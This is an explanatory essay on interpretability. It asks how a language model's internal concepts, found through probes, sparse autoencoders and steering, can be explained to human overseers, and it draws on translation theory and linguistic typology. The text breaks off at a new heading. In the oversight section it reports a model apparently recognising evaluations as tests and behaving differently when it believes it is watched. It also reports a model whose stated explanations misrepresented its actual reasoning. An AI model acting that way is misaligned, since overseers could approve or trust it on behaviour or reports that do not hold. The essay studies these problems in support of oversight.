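# Explaining an AI model's concepts to human overseers when no human concept matches exactly

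## What a model concept is and why overseers need it explained

A large language model is a program that continues text. By training on a very large body of writing, it learns to sort what it reads into kinds, which it uses to work out what to write next. Many of these match things people have names for, such as a famous bridge or a favourable film review. Others match no human word, or none that anyone has found. This is a problem for overseers, the people who must judge, correct or approve a model's behaviour, because they can reason about what a model represents only once someone has put it in terms they understand. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such models, treat this as a problem of translation.

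The usual example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind the move, a pattern on the board that no human player had thought of and that people have yet to understand. In an earlier talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that players can perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, over pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it to other moves of its kind.

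The example does not prove that the program held an unfamiliar concept. Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 figure for Lee's own move 78, which won him the fourth game, so the figure measures only how rare a move is. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. A program could therefore surprise everyone without holding an unfamiliar concept, and researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it holds one.

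### From text to activations

A language model works on numbers, so it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare this first list to a dictionary definition that ignores context. At this stage, "bank" gets the same list in a sentence about fishing as in one about mortgages.

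The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. If "water", "mud" and "fish" came before "bank", these layers shift the numbers for "bank" towards the riverside sense. Other layers, placed between the attention layers, process each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

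An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position. In today's large models, this list has thousands of numbers. We can think of it as a point in a space with one dimension per number or, more usefully here, as an arrow from the origin to that point.

### Concepts as directions

Suppose an activation had only two entries, (3, 4), and we compared it with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a score of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. The activation (4, −3) is just as long, but its score is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. If texts about furry animals reliably produced activations with high scores on this direction, and other texts did not, the direction would be a candidate for the concept of furriness.

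The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts in this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact form of it, in which an activation $h$ is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

A model can hold more concepts than an activation has entries, because a space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. These directions interfere slightly, so a strong score on one has a small effect on the scores of its neighbours. Researchers also learn very little from reading the entries one at a time, since a single entry may take part in dozens or hundreds of concepts.

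To stand for something, a direction must do more than score high on the right texts. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the other requirements with a direction that researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages, and to images of it. It reached its highest scores only for that bridge, so it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The model also used the direction. When the researchers forced the score to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

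Not every concept is so obliging. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that the hypothesis holds for some concepts, in some models, at some layers. Language models lay out the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, concept and test data $D$, and they split it in two. The first half says that a linear readout of the activation recovers the concept with a small enough average error:

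$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell\,(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the right answer about the concept, $W$ and $b$ are the readout's fitted parameters, $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake and $\varepsilon$ is the error we tolerate. The second half is the condition that editing the activation changes the model's output in the corresponding way. A model concept must meet both conditions because it is a distinction that the model both represents internally and uses.

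Researchers find such directions in three main ways. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label people have supplied, such as "this review is positive". It shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The second is a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. People then read the texts that score highest on an entry and give it a short name, called a feature label. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether the entries are the model's own concepts or partly products of the method. The third is to contrast inputs that have some property with inputs that lack it, and take the direction that separates their activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language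 Models* (2026) points out that this direction can also capture other differences between the two sets.

Probes and most contrasts start from a distinction that a person has chosen, so they can miss a concept if the person chooses the wrong one. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Probes for black stones against white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone", from the view of the player about to move, reached 99 per cent. The model tracked the board almost perfectly, but it represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers could describe this distinction in ordinary English once they thought of it.

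### Two overlapping sets

In a 2022 conference keynote, Kim used a diagram to illustrate the case where humans have no words for a machine's concept. It shows two overlapping circles, H for what humans have a representation of and M for what machines do. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she placed move 37 in the part of M outside H. Schut and colleagues write the shared region as M ∩ H, the human-only region as H − M and the machine-only region as M − H.

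There is good evidence that the shared region contains some concepts, even for a machine that never learned from people. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess purely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut and colleagues then searched AlphaZero for machine-only concepts and found evidence that it has some. Kim's example for the human-only region is a value that people care about and that a machine does not yet have the vocabulary to express.

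This picture is simplified. H differs from person to person. Schut and colleagues took their chess concepts to four grandmasters because few other people were likely to understand them. In oversight, the relevant H is that of whoever has to make the decision. People can also have a concept without a word for it, so a missing word does not by itself put a concept in M − H.

Hewitt and colleagues go further and expect that even where humans and a machine seem to share a concept, careful inspection will show that their versions differ. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single number inside a 2017 OpenAI model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would call what it tracks "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways nobody has worked out. They take this difference as a premise and offer no measurement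 of it, but cases that fit are easy to find. Beckmann and Queloz note that another direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "transit infrastructure", responds to wormholes as well as to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges.

If Hewitt and colleagues are right, overseers should be at least as suspicious of familiar-looking concepts as of strange ones. An overseer who reads the label "transit infrastructure" has no reason to ask about wormholes, whereas one who finds an unnamed concept knows there is something to learn. Researchers disagree about whether human and machine concepts converge as models improve, but overseers have to work with the current model either way.

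### What an overseer does with an explanation

Kim conjectures that the machine behaviour people are least prepared for will come from M − H, which gives overseers a reason to want that region explained. Another reason is emerging in law. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. These rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 14 does not mention activations or concepts, but an explanation of a concept is worth having insofar as it helps overseers meet these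 requirements.

One of an overseer's jobs is to approve or refuse a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations into English. The company has used it to audit new Claude models before release. On one set of coding problems, the method's output suggested that Claude took the task for a test 26 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent in ordinary use. A model may behave well because it represents its situation as a test, and an overseer who does not know this could approve it based on behaviour that will not continue in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

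Overseers also need explanations so they can correct a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the same method helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. Correction requires a more precise explanation than approval does. A roughly correct description may be enough to hold back a release, but someone deciding which data to remove needs to know exactly what the concept covers.

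Overseers need to predict how a model will handle untested cases before they approve it, and what a change will do before they correct it. Researchers can measure how well people make such predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, an observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if a model gives different diagnoses to two heart patients who differ only in age, its explanation of the first diagnosis should let a reader predict the second.

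Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 0.3. Mayne and colleagues had 18 models explain their own answers to questions about health, business and ethics, then tested the explanations on 7,000 altered cases. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight into the men, citing a principle of not actively intervening, but when the men and women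 were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

Those were yes-or-no questions about tidy records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not help observers. Training the models to explain themselves produced confident, specific and often false statements, which helped weak observers and misled strong ones. The observers in both studies were language models, so the results give little direct evidence about human readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) is one of the few studies that also tested people.

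All of this work concerns explanations of single decisions, but the same standard applies to concepts. A good explanation of a model concept lets overseers predict which new inputs the model will count as instances and what it will do as a result. By that standard, "transit infrastructure" is a decent explanation, though it fails on wormholes. How much that failure matters depends on what the model is used for.

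### A problem of translation

Translators often face this problem when one language has no word for something that another names with a single word, which linguists call a lexical gap. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and sociable cosiness, and the Korean *jeong*, which "affection" translates poorly. In her talk, Kim needed several sentences to explain that *jeong* lies somewhere between liking and love, is never romantic, and has to grow over time. She said she would have to tell her listeners a great deal about Korean culture to convey it fully.

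A model concept is like a foreign word, and the overseer is like a reader who doesn't know the language. Explaining the concept is somewhat harder than translating the word, though. Kim speaks both Korean and English and can tell when a translation is wrong, but nobody understands a model's activations that well. Kim also points out that people and machines do not share even basic things like having families or wanting to survive. Since no bilingual person can check the explanation, whoever writes it has to test it against the model's behaviour. They still have the same options as a translator, which are to use the nearest existing word (approximation), import or coin a new one (borrowing), describe the concept in several existing words (paraphrase), or show examples of it (illustration).

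## How translators and typologists handle words without a counterpart

Before choosing among these options, a translator has to work out what kind of gap she faces. In her 1992 textbook *In Other Words*, Mona Baker describes eleven ways a word can lack a direct equivalent and eight strategies professional translators use in response. She gives no rule for matching strategies to types of gap. She thinks it is neither possible nor helpful to look for one, because the right choice also depends on the context and the translation's purpose.

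### What can be missing

Sometimes readers don't know the thing a word refers to. Few people outside Britain know what an airing cupboard is, and Russian translators often call the Speaker of the House of Commons the "Chairman", which doesn't convey the Speaker's independence. In other cases, readers understand the idea but have no word for it, as with *savoury*, which has no equivalent in many languages. Some words are hard to translate only because a translator needs a whole sentence to convey their full meaning. The Brazilian word *arruação* refers to clearing the rubbish from under coffee trees and heaping it in the middle of the row, so that workers can recover the beans that fall during the harvest.

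An overseer may need only a good label for a model concept that is like *savoury*, but if the concept is more like an airing cupboard, somebody has to explain what it is before a label will help.

Two languages may also divide the same range of meanings differently. Indonesian has one word for going out in the rain without knowing that it is raining (*kehujanan*) and another for doing so knowingly (*hujan-hujanan*), so a translator working from English into Indonesian may need to find out whether the person knew, which the English text may not say. For temperature, English mainly uses four words, *cold*, *cool*, *warm* and *hot*. Modern Arabic also has four, but *baarid* covers both cold and cool, while *haar* is used for hot weather and *saakhin* for hot objects. English therefore makes a finer distinction among low temperatures and Arabic among high ones, which a count of the words would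 not show.

A language may have specific words but lack the general one. Russian has expressions for various kinds of facilities, such as means of transport and essential equipment, but no ready word for *facilities*. More often the specific word is missing. Many languages have no equivalents for *bungalow*, *croft* and *lodge*. Languages can also differ in point of view, as with Japanese, which has six verbs for *give* and chooses between them by who gives to whom. The Othello model's use of "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white is also a difference in point of view.

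Two words can refer to the same things but express different attitudes. The traditional Arabic term for homosexuality literally means "sexual perversion", so it is hard to use in a neutral sentence. Baker observes that attitude is easier to add than to remove. A translator can render *batter* in Japanese as *tataku*, "to beat", and add "savagely", but no modifier removes the condemnation from the Arabic term. Arabic speakers have since coined a less judgemental word.

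Baker's remaining kinds matter less for explaining a concept. They concern word endings, how often a language uses a given form, and the prestige of foreign words. She also warns that many gaps are not worth explaining in full. A translator who fully explains every word distracts the reader from the few that the text depends on.

### What translators do about it

Baker compares four translations of a leaflet for a British car museum, which promised food for every taste, from the gourmet to the "Cream Tea expert". A cream tea is an afternoon meal of tea and scones with jam and clotted cream, and it has no equivalent in other cultures. The Italian translator wrote "expert in pastry". The German translator kept *Cream-Tea* in inverted commas without explaining it, apparently trusting that Germans who read such a leaflet would know the custom. The French version offered an English-style tea salon,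 and the Japanese version a shop that specialises in cream cakes and tea. All four translated the same phrase for much the same purpose, so nobody could have predicted their solutions from the type of gap alone.

The Italian solution is what Baker calls cultural substitution. The translator replaces the original expression with one that has a different meaning but is likely to have a similar effect on the reader. The Greek translator of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* went much further. Hawking opens with an old lady who tells a scientist that the world rests on an endless tower of turtles. In the Greek version, the Queen from *Alice in Wonderland* tells Alice that it rests on an endless pack of cards. Substitution gives readers something they already know, but they can't tell that the original was different. The missionary Francis Xavier had this problem in sixteenth-century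 Japan when he called the Christian God Dainichi, the name of a buddha.

A safer choice is a more general word. For the instruction to shampoo the hair, Spanish and Arabic translators wrote "wash". Anyone who shampoos hair also washes it, so the general word covers every case of shampooing, but it also covers many other cases. A translator can also choose a more neutral word. In a ceramics company's brochure, somebody "mumbles" that the competitors do it. The nearest Italian verb, *mugugnare*, implies discontent, while the English implies embarrassment or confusion, so the translator wrote *suggerisce*, "suggests", and gave up the tone.

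Translators can avoid a false equivalent by borrowing the original word. An Arabic leaflet on hair care kept the English word "cap" in inverted commas and explained that it was a plastic hat to cover the hair. After one such explanation, the translator can use the loan word on its own, which makes the method especially useful for words that recur in a text. Chinese translators of Buddhist scriptures also borrowed some Sanskrit terms by sound. But translators can't control how a loan word's meaning changes once people start using it. In Japanese, for example, *feminist* usually describes a man who is excessively soft with women.

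Baker divides paraphrase in two. If the language has a related word, the translator can build on it, as when an Arabic translator turned "creamy" into "resembles cream". If it has none, she has to unpack the meaning in other words, and so *affidavit* became a written communication supported by an oath. Paraphrase can be very precise about the facts. It is also clumsy, and it loses the associations of the original, because associations belong to fixed expressions that people have met many times before. (Some linguists hope to write all such paraphrases with a few dozen simple words that they believe every language has.)

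The last two strategies on the list are omission and illustration. When an English carpet maker announced that a new range was "already creating great interest", the Arabic translator dropped "already", losing the suggestion that the interest had come sooner than expected. Baker would leave words out only as a last resort. Illustration suits physical things when space is short. Arabic has no handy way of saying "tagged teabag", so a Lipton packet for the Arab market carried a picture of one.

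Jean-Paul Vinay and Jean Darbelnet sort the options differently. *Translation Procedures*, a university handout, lists the seven procedures they drew from their comparison of French and English, first published in 1958. Two of these, loan and adaptation, correspond to Baker's loan word and cultural substitution. A third, calque, which Baker does not list separately, falls somewhere between borrowing and paraphrase. It means translating a foreign expression part by part, as Spanish speakers did when they made *rascacielos* from *skyscraper*. The others are literal translation, transposition (a change of grammar), modulation (a change of viewpoint, such as *poco profundo*, "not very deep", for *shallow*) and equivalence (replacing one set phrase with another).

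Chesterman's *Translation strategies* (2016) lists thirty strategies, ten each for changes of syntax, meaning and pragmatics. They include loans and calques, paraphrase, "cultural filtering", and the move to a more general word, which he puts under "hyponymy". These longer schemes cover nearly everything a translator might do to a text. Baker's scheme is more useful here because she starts from a missing word, as an overseer does.

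### Can every language express everything?

Roman Jakobson argued in his 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* that "all cognitive experience and its classification is conveyable in any existing language." Where speakers lack a word, they can borrow one, coin one, extend the meaning of an existing one or describe the thing in several words. When the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia acquired a written language, they called a screw a "rotating nail", chalk "writing soap" and a watch a "hammering heart".

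Jakobson's argument rests partly on his definition of meaning. He held that the meaning of a sign is its translation into some further sign, which makes untranslatable cognitive content a contradiction in terms. This definition is plausible for words, which people use to communicate, but it gives much less assurance that a direction in a model's activations can be translated, since nobody has ever used one to communicate.

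Even for human languages, Jakobson's claim is weaker than it sounds, because he puts no limit on the length of a translation. Spanish has *tuerto* where English needs "blind in one eye". The University of Cambridge's *Equivalence and Translation Loss*, part of an online toolkit for translators, compares translation loss to the energy that every machine wastes, because a translator can reduce the loss and decide where it falls but cannot eliminate it. Sometimes there is no room for a longer version. Baker gives subtitles, packaging and book titles as examples, and an overseer with several hundred feature labels to read faces nearly the same limit.

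Jakobson himself noted the further difficulty that languages differ "in what they must convey and not in what they may convey". To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, one has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed. The Russian sentence does not specify whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker. If translators passed an isolated sentence back and forth often enough, its original content could disappear, which the linguist Serge Karcevski compared to a series of bad currency exchanges. More context reduces the loss. English likewise forces anyone describing a model's concept to choose between singular and plural and between past and present tense, whether or not the model represents those differences.

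A translation can also miss a word's connotations. Jakobson restricted his claim to cognitive content and made an exception for jokes, dreams, magic and above all poetry, where even grammar carries meaning. The word for sin is feminine in German but masculine in Russian, so the Russian painter Repin could not understand why German artists had painted Sin as a woman. Connotation can affect oversight too. If two people agree about which texts activate a direction, but one calls it "persuasion" and the other "manipulation", their readers could easily come to different decisions about the model.

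Jakobson was also sceptical that pointing at a thing could teach someone what a word means. If somebody points at a box of camembert and says "cheese", the learner cannot tell whether the word means this cheese, any cheese, any food or any box. The philosopher W. V. Quine based a famous argument on a similar puzzle about the invented word *gavagai*. Jakobson concluded that people need other words to introduce an unfamiliar one. He wanted bilingual dictionaries to carefully compare what each pair of corresponding words covers. The English word *cheese*, for instance, covers cottage cheese, but the Russian *syr* does not.

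### A yardstick that belongs to neither language

Language typologists compare many languages to find out how they vary and what they share. They describe each language once, against a common standard, because they could not write the kind of dictionary Jakobson described for every pair of languages. The 699 languages in one study of kinship terms, for example, form 243,951 pairs.

Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, calls this kind of standard a comparative concept. Linguists need descriptive categories to describe a particular language in its own terms. To compare languages, they need comparative concepts, which they create for the purpose and which need not correspond to a category in any language. He defines a dative case, for example, as a marker that can indicate the recipient with verbs such as "give" and "sell", provided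 that the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both fit this definition. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not, despite its name. The Russian and Finnish cases have many other uses that they do not share, so matching the same comparative concept shows only that they are alike in this one respect.

On this view, a comparative concept can be more or less useful, but not right or wrong. Haspelmath uses this point to resolve a dispute over whether Guaraní, a South American language, has tense on its nouns. One side counted any marker that affects how a word is interpreted in time as a tense marker and found some, while the other set stricter conditions and found none. They were answering different questions and agreed more than they realised. Some arguments about whether a model "really" has a concept of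 deception may also arise because people define the concept differently.

A small grid of kinship terms shows how comparative concepts help with a missing word. The left-hand column belongs to neither language.

| Comparative concept | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| older brother | brother | *kakak* |
| younger brother | brother | *adik* |
| older sister | sister | *kakak* |
| younger sister | sister | *adik* |

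The English words distinguish siblings by sex and the Indonesian ones by age, so none of the four words has a counterpart in the other language. The grid also shows how each substitute fails. For example, *kakak* as a translation of "brother" covers older brothers but excludes younger ones and includes older sisters.

*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) presents a kinship resource built on this principle for the 699 languages. It covers 198 concepts and records 1,911 words and 37,370 lexical gaps. *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* (Khalilia, Bella and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to seven Arabic dialects and three Indonesian languages, and reports diversity even within these closely related communities.

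A grid shows only the differences that its rows separate. Dutch *middag* and German *Mittag* both match "time of day that includes noon", but only the Dutch word also covers the afternoon. If that were the only row, the two words would look equivalent. In the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Concepts*, Croft therefore recommends using the narrowest functions one can find as the rows. Some researchers use single pictures or video clips, such as clips of people cutting and breaking things, and record which word speakers use for each. For a model, the obvious equivalent is a fixed collection of texts that people sort by their own concept and researchers score on the model's direction. The collection needs variety, because without texts about wormholes, "transit infrastructure" would have seemed a better label than it was.

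Since the 1970s and 1980s, some typologists have also guarded against confusion by capitalising the categories of particular languages, as in "the Russian Perfective", and writing comparative concepts in lower case. Croft explains that a language's category is a unique historical thing, like the language itself, and so takes a proper name. The subscript M that Hewitt and colleagues would attach to a model's "sentiment" similarly distinguishes the model's concept from the human one.

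### Doubts about the separation

Several linguists think Haspelmath draws too sharp a line. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argues that he never properly defines what it would take for one category to be an instance of another. She proposes that B is an instance of A if B has all of A's properties and at least one more. If $P(A)$ is the set of A's properties, the condition is

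$$P(A) \subsetneq P(B)$$

The Russian Dative has every property in Haspelmath's definition of a dative case, plus several other properties, so it counts as an instance. A comparative concept would then be an ordinary but very general category that applies to more than one language.

Himmelmann (2021), in *Against trivializing language description (and comparison)*, objects by pointing to how linguists work. In Wooi, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, a phrase that amounts to "John they" means John and his associates, and earlier descriptions treated the pronoun as a marker of that meaning. But Wooi speakers also use pronouns after a name that refers to only one person, and after nouns such as "old people". To make sense of this, Himmelmann looked at other languages in which pronouns behave somewhat like articles, and listed properties to check in Wooi. He thinks good description always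 involves such comparison. He adds that comparing languages would have no empirical content if their categories shared no properties with the concepts linguists use to compare them.

Lander and Arkadiev (2016) likewise argue that comparative concepts need not be independent of descriptive categories. Newmeyer replied to Haspelmath in *On comparative concepts and descriptive categories* (2010), published the same year as Haspelmath's article. *Theories of language, language comparison, and grammatical description: Correcting Haspelmath* (2021) suggests that the debate has been inconclusive mainly because Haspelmath's informal account hides formal flaws.

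Haspelmath (2018), in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, answers his critics by likening comparative concepts to mountains and planets. People have to decide what counts as a mountain or a planet, as astronomers did when they excluded Pluto in 2006, whereas red foxes form a natural group whether or not anyone observes them. Calling a Spanish construction "progressive" therefore adds nothing to a full description of how Spanish speakers use it. He concedes that some comparative concepts are so close to the categories of particular languages that the two are hard to distinguish.

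Himmelmann says that he and Haspelmath do not disagree about fine-grained standards such as pictures and translation contexts, so their dispute does not affect the grid, which is the part of the method that overseers need most. Haspelmath's warning about labels may apply less strictly to language models than to languages. He says that the categories of two languages have no causal connection unless the languages share an ancestor or have influenced each other. A language model learns from human writing, which is much like being influenced by another language. When one of its concepts resembles a human one, the resemblance is probably not a coincidence, and the human label is some guide to cases nobody has checked. The same inference would be riskier for AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from.

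### What translators choose in practice

Baker's examples show which strategies professionals can use, but not how often they use them or how well they work. *Translation-Strategies Use* (Aguado-Giménez and Pérez-Paredes, 2005) reports some figures for students. The researchers taught translation theory, including Baker's strategies, for a semester to 160 third-year students of English at the University of Murcia in Spain. The students then translated the video blurb for *Shakespeare in Love* into Spanish without dictionaries, and the researchers assessed their translations of seven noun phrases.

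On average, 31 per cent of the answers were exact equivalents, 32 per cent were acceptable solutions that used some strategy, and 37 per cent were unacceptable. The results varied widely between phrases. For "best supporting actress", 86 per cent of the students found the exact equivalent. For "a truly can't-miss motion picture event", only 15 per cent did, but another 54 per cent found an acceptable solution. Nearly all of these changed the grammar, for example by saying that one has to see the film. Vinay and Darbelnet would call this transposition. It is not on Baker's list, so the researchers had to add a category for it. Nobody used cultural substitution, which the researchers attributed to the students' limited command of the language.

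These figures are weak evidence about real lexical gaps, because all seven phrases had Spanish equivalents that the students did not know. They also do not confirm the researchers' suggestion that teaching the strategies helped, because there was no comparison group of students who had not taken the course.

In the blurb, "this witty, sexy smash features" the actress Gwyneth Paltrow, but many Spanish students took the verb "features" for a noun and called Paltrow witty and sexy. Of the 140 native speakers of Spanish, 78.5 per cent translated the phrase unacceptably, against three of the 17 native speakers of English. The English speakers did worse on "this funny behind-the-scenes look", which 88 per cent of them failed to translate acceptably, against 58 per cent of the Spanish speakers. The English group is small, but the pattern makes sense, because understanding the original and finding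 words for it are separate skills.

### Where the analogy stops

The researchers in Murcia could tell these two kinds of failure apart because they knew both languages. Baker assumes that a translator first understands the source text on its own terms. Nobody starts with that understanding of a model's activations. A researcher has to work out what a direction represents and find words for it at the same time, so when the description is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the mistake is in the interpretation or the wording.

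Jakobson thought that anyone who can speak a language can also talk about it, and can therefore explain and redefine its words. A language model can talk about English, but its activations are not sentences of English, and producing them does not make it an authority on them. Asking a model about its activations is therefore different from asking a native speaker about a word. The Qwen models that researchers trained to explain themselves were unreliable even about their own behaviour.

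Translators also rely on a world that both peoples share. The kinship grid works because people everywhere have older and younger siblings, whatever they call them, and speakers of any language can watch a video of somebody breaking a stick. Even human cultures don't share everything, and Croft notes that words for local customs, plants and animals may have no counterparts elsewhere. The problem is greater with a model, because researchers choose the rows of the grid and the model may sort texts by a property that none of them thought to include. Speakers of a language would also eventually notice and correct a foreigner who misused one of their words, but a model's concept has no community of speakers to correct researchers who misunderstand it.

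A linguist who is unsure whether she has understood the Korean word *jeong* has to ask more Korean speakers, but interpretability researchers can examine the model directly. They can read every number in an activation, rerun a text with one word changed, and strengthen or weaken a direction in the model's activations to see how its behavior changes, as Anthropic did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

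## Establishing that no human concept matches, and where the difference lies

Researchers can use this access to check whether a human concept matches a model's, but they disagree about how often to expect a match. If models come to categorize things as people do, an overseer mainly needs a good way to translate the model's concepts into human ones. Otherwise, mismatches are normal and somebody has to measure each one.

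### How large is the gap?

The usual argument for a small gap is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever the networks' design and whether they learn from text or images. Much of their evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model places closest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the two sets of neighbours matched. If $N^a_k(i)$ and $N^b_k(i)$ are the two models' $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$, the score for that item is

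$$s_i = \frac{|N^a_k(i) \cap N^b_k(i)|}{k}$$

More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models converge as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what they converge to.

An embedding is a list of numbers that some models produce to represent a whole text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's without giving it any text embedded by both models. They tested it on batches of 8,192 texts like those it had trained on. In 18 of 20 model pairings, more than 90 per cent of the converted embeddings were closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to its embedding of any other text in the batch.

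The translator did much worse on patient records. When it converted embeddings from the model Granite to the model GTE, its success rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The average similarity between the converted embedding and the right one fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The converted embeddings were still roughly right, but most did not identify the right patient.

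Work from 2026 suggests this is a general pattern. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike by chance, because they have longer activations and more layers to compare. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their images, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models also increasingly agree on the shortest set of links that joins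 all the items into one network, though again much less on distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the shared neighbours mean much. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent of the collection, so two models can agree because neither has anything closer to choose. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. With more to choose from, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both choices are reasonable.

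These studies compare models with other models, but an overseer needs to know how models compare with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies in which larger language models match human brain activity better than smaller ones. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 models with human judgements of which things are similar, and reports that layer width predicted the match better than total model size or the amount of training text.

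Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 people and five language models to rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions of meaning. They then tested how well the ratings explained the way listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's. Larger models came closer to people, but differences remained. These were largest in animacy, emotion and socialness, and overseers care a great deal about the last two. But the study used the ratings models gave when asked, so it does not directly show what their activations represent.

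The best evidence for a widening gap comes from vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that image classifiers became better at predicting neuron activity in monkeys' visual cortex until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, but that more accurate classifiers predicted it less well. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate classifiers relied on different parts, including backgrounds and watermarks. The researchers could reverse this trend by training classifiers to use the parts that people had marked.

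Hewitt and colleagues expect something similar of AI in general. They think superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, because such machines can by definition do things that people do not know how to do, though they concede that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. But as with AlphaGo, superhuman performance need not involve unfamiliar concepts. They give stronger evidence when they point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody can yet explain why.

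I don't think the evidence settles this for every model, but most of it is consistent with models sharing broad categories with each other, and probably with people, while differing on finer distinctions. An overseer should therefore expect to find a human word that fits the model's concept in most cases but not in borderline ones.

### A condition that guarantees translation

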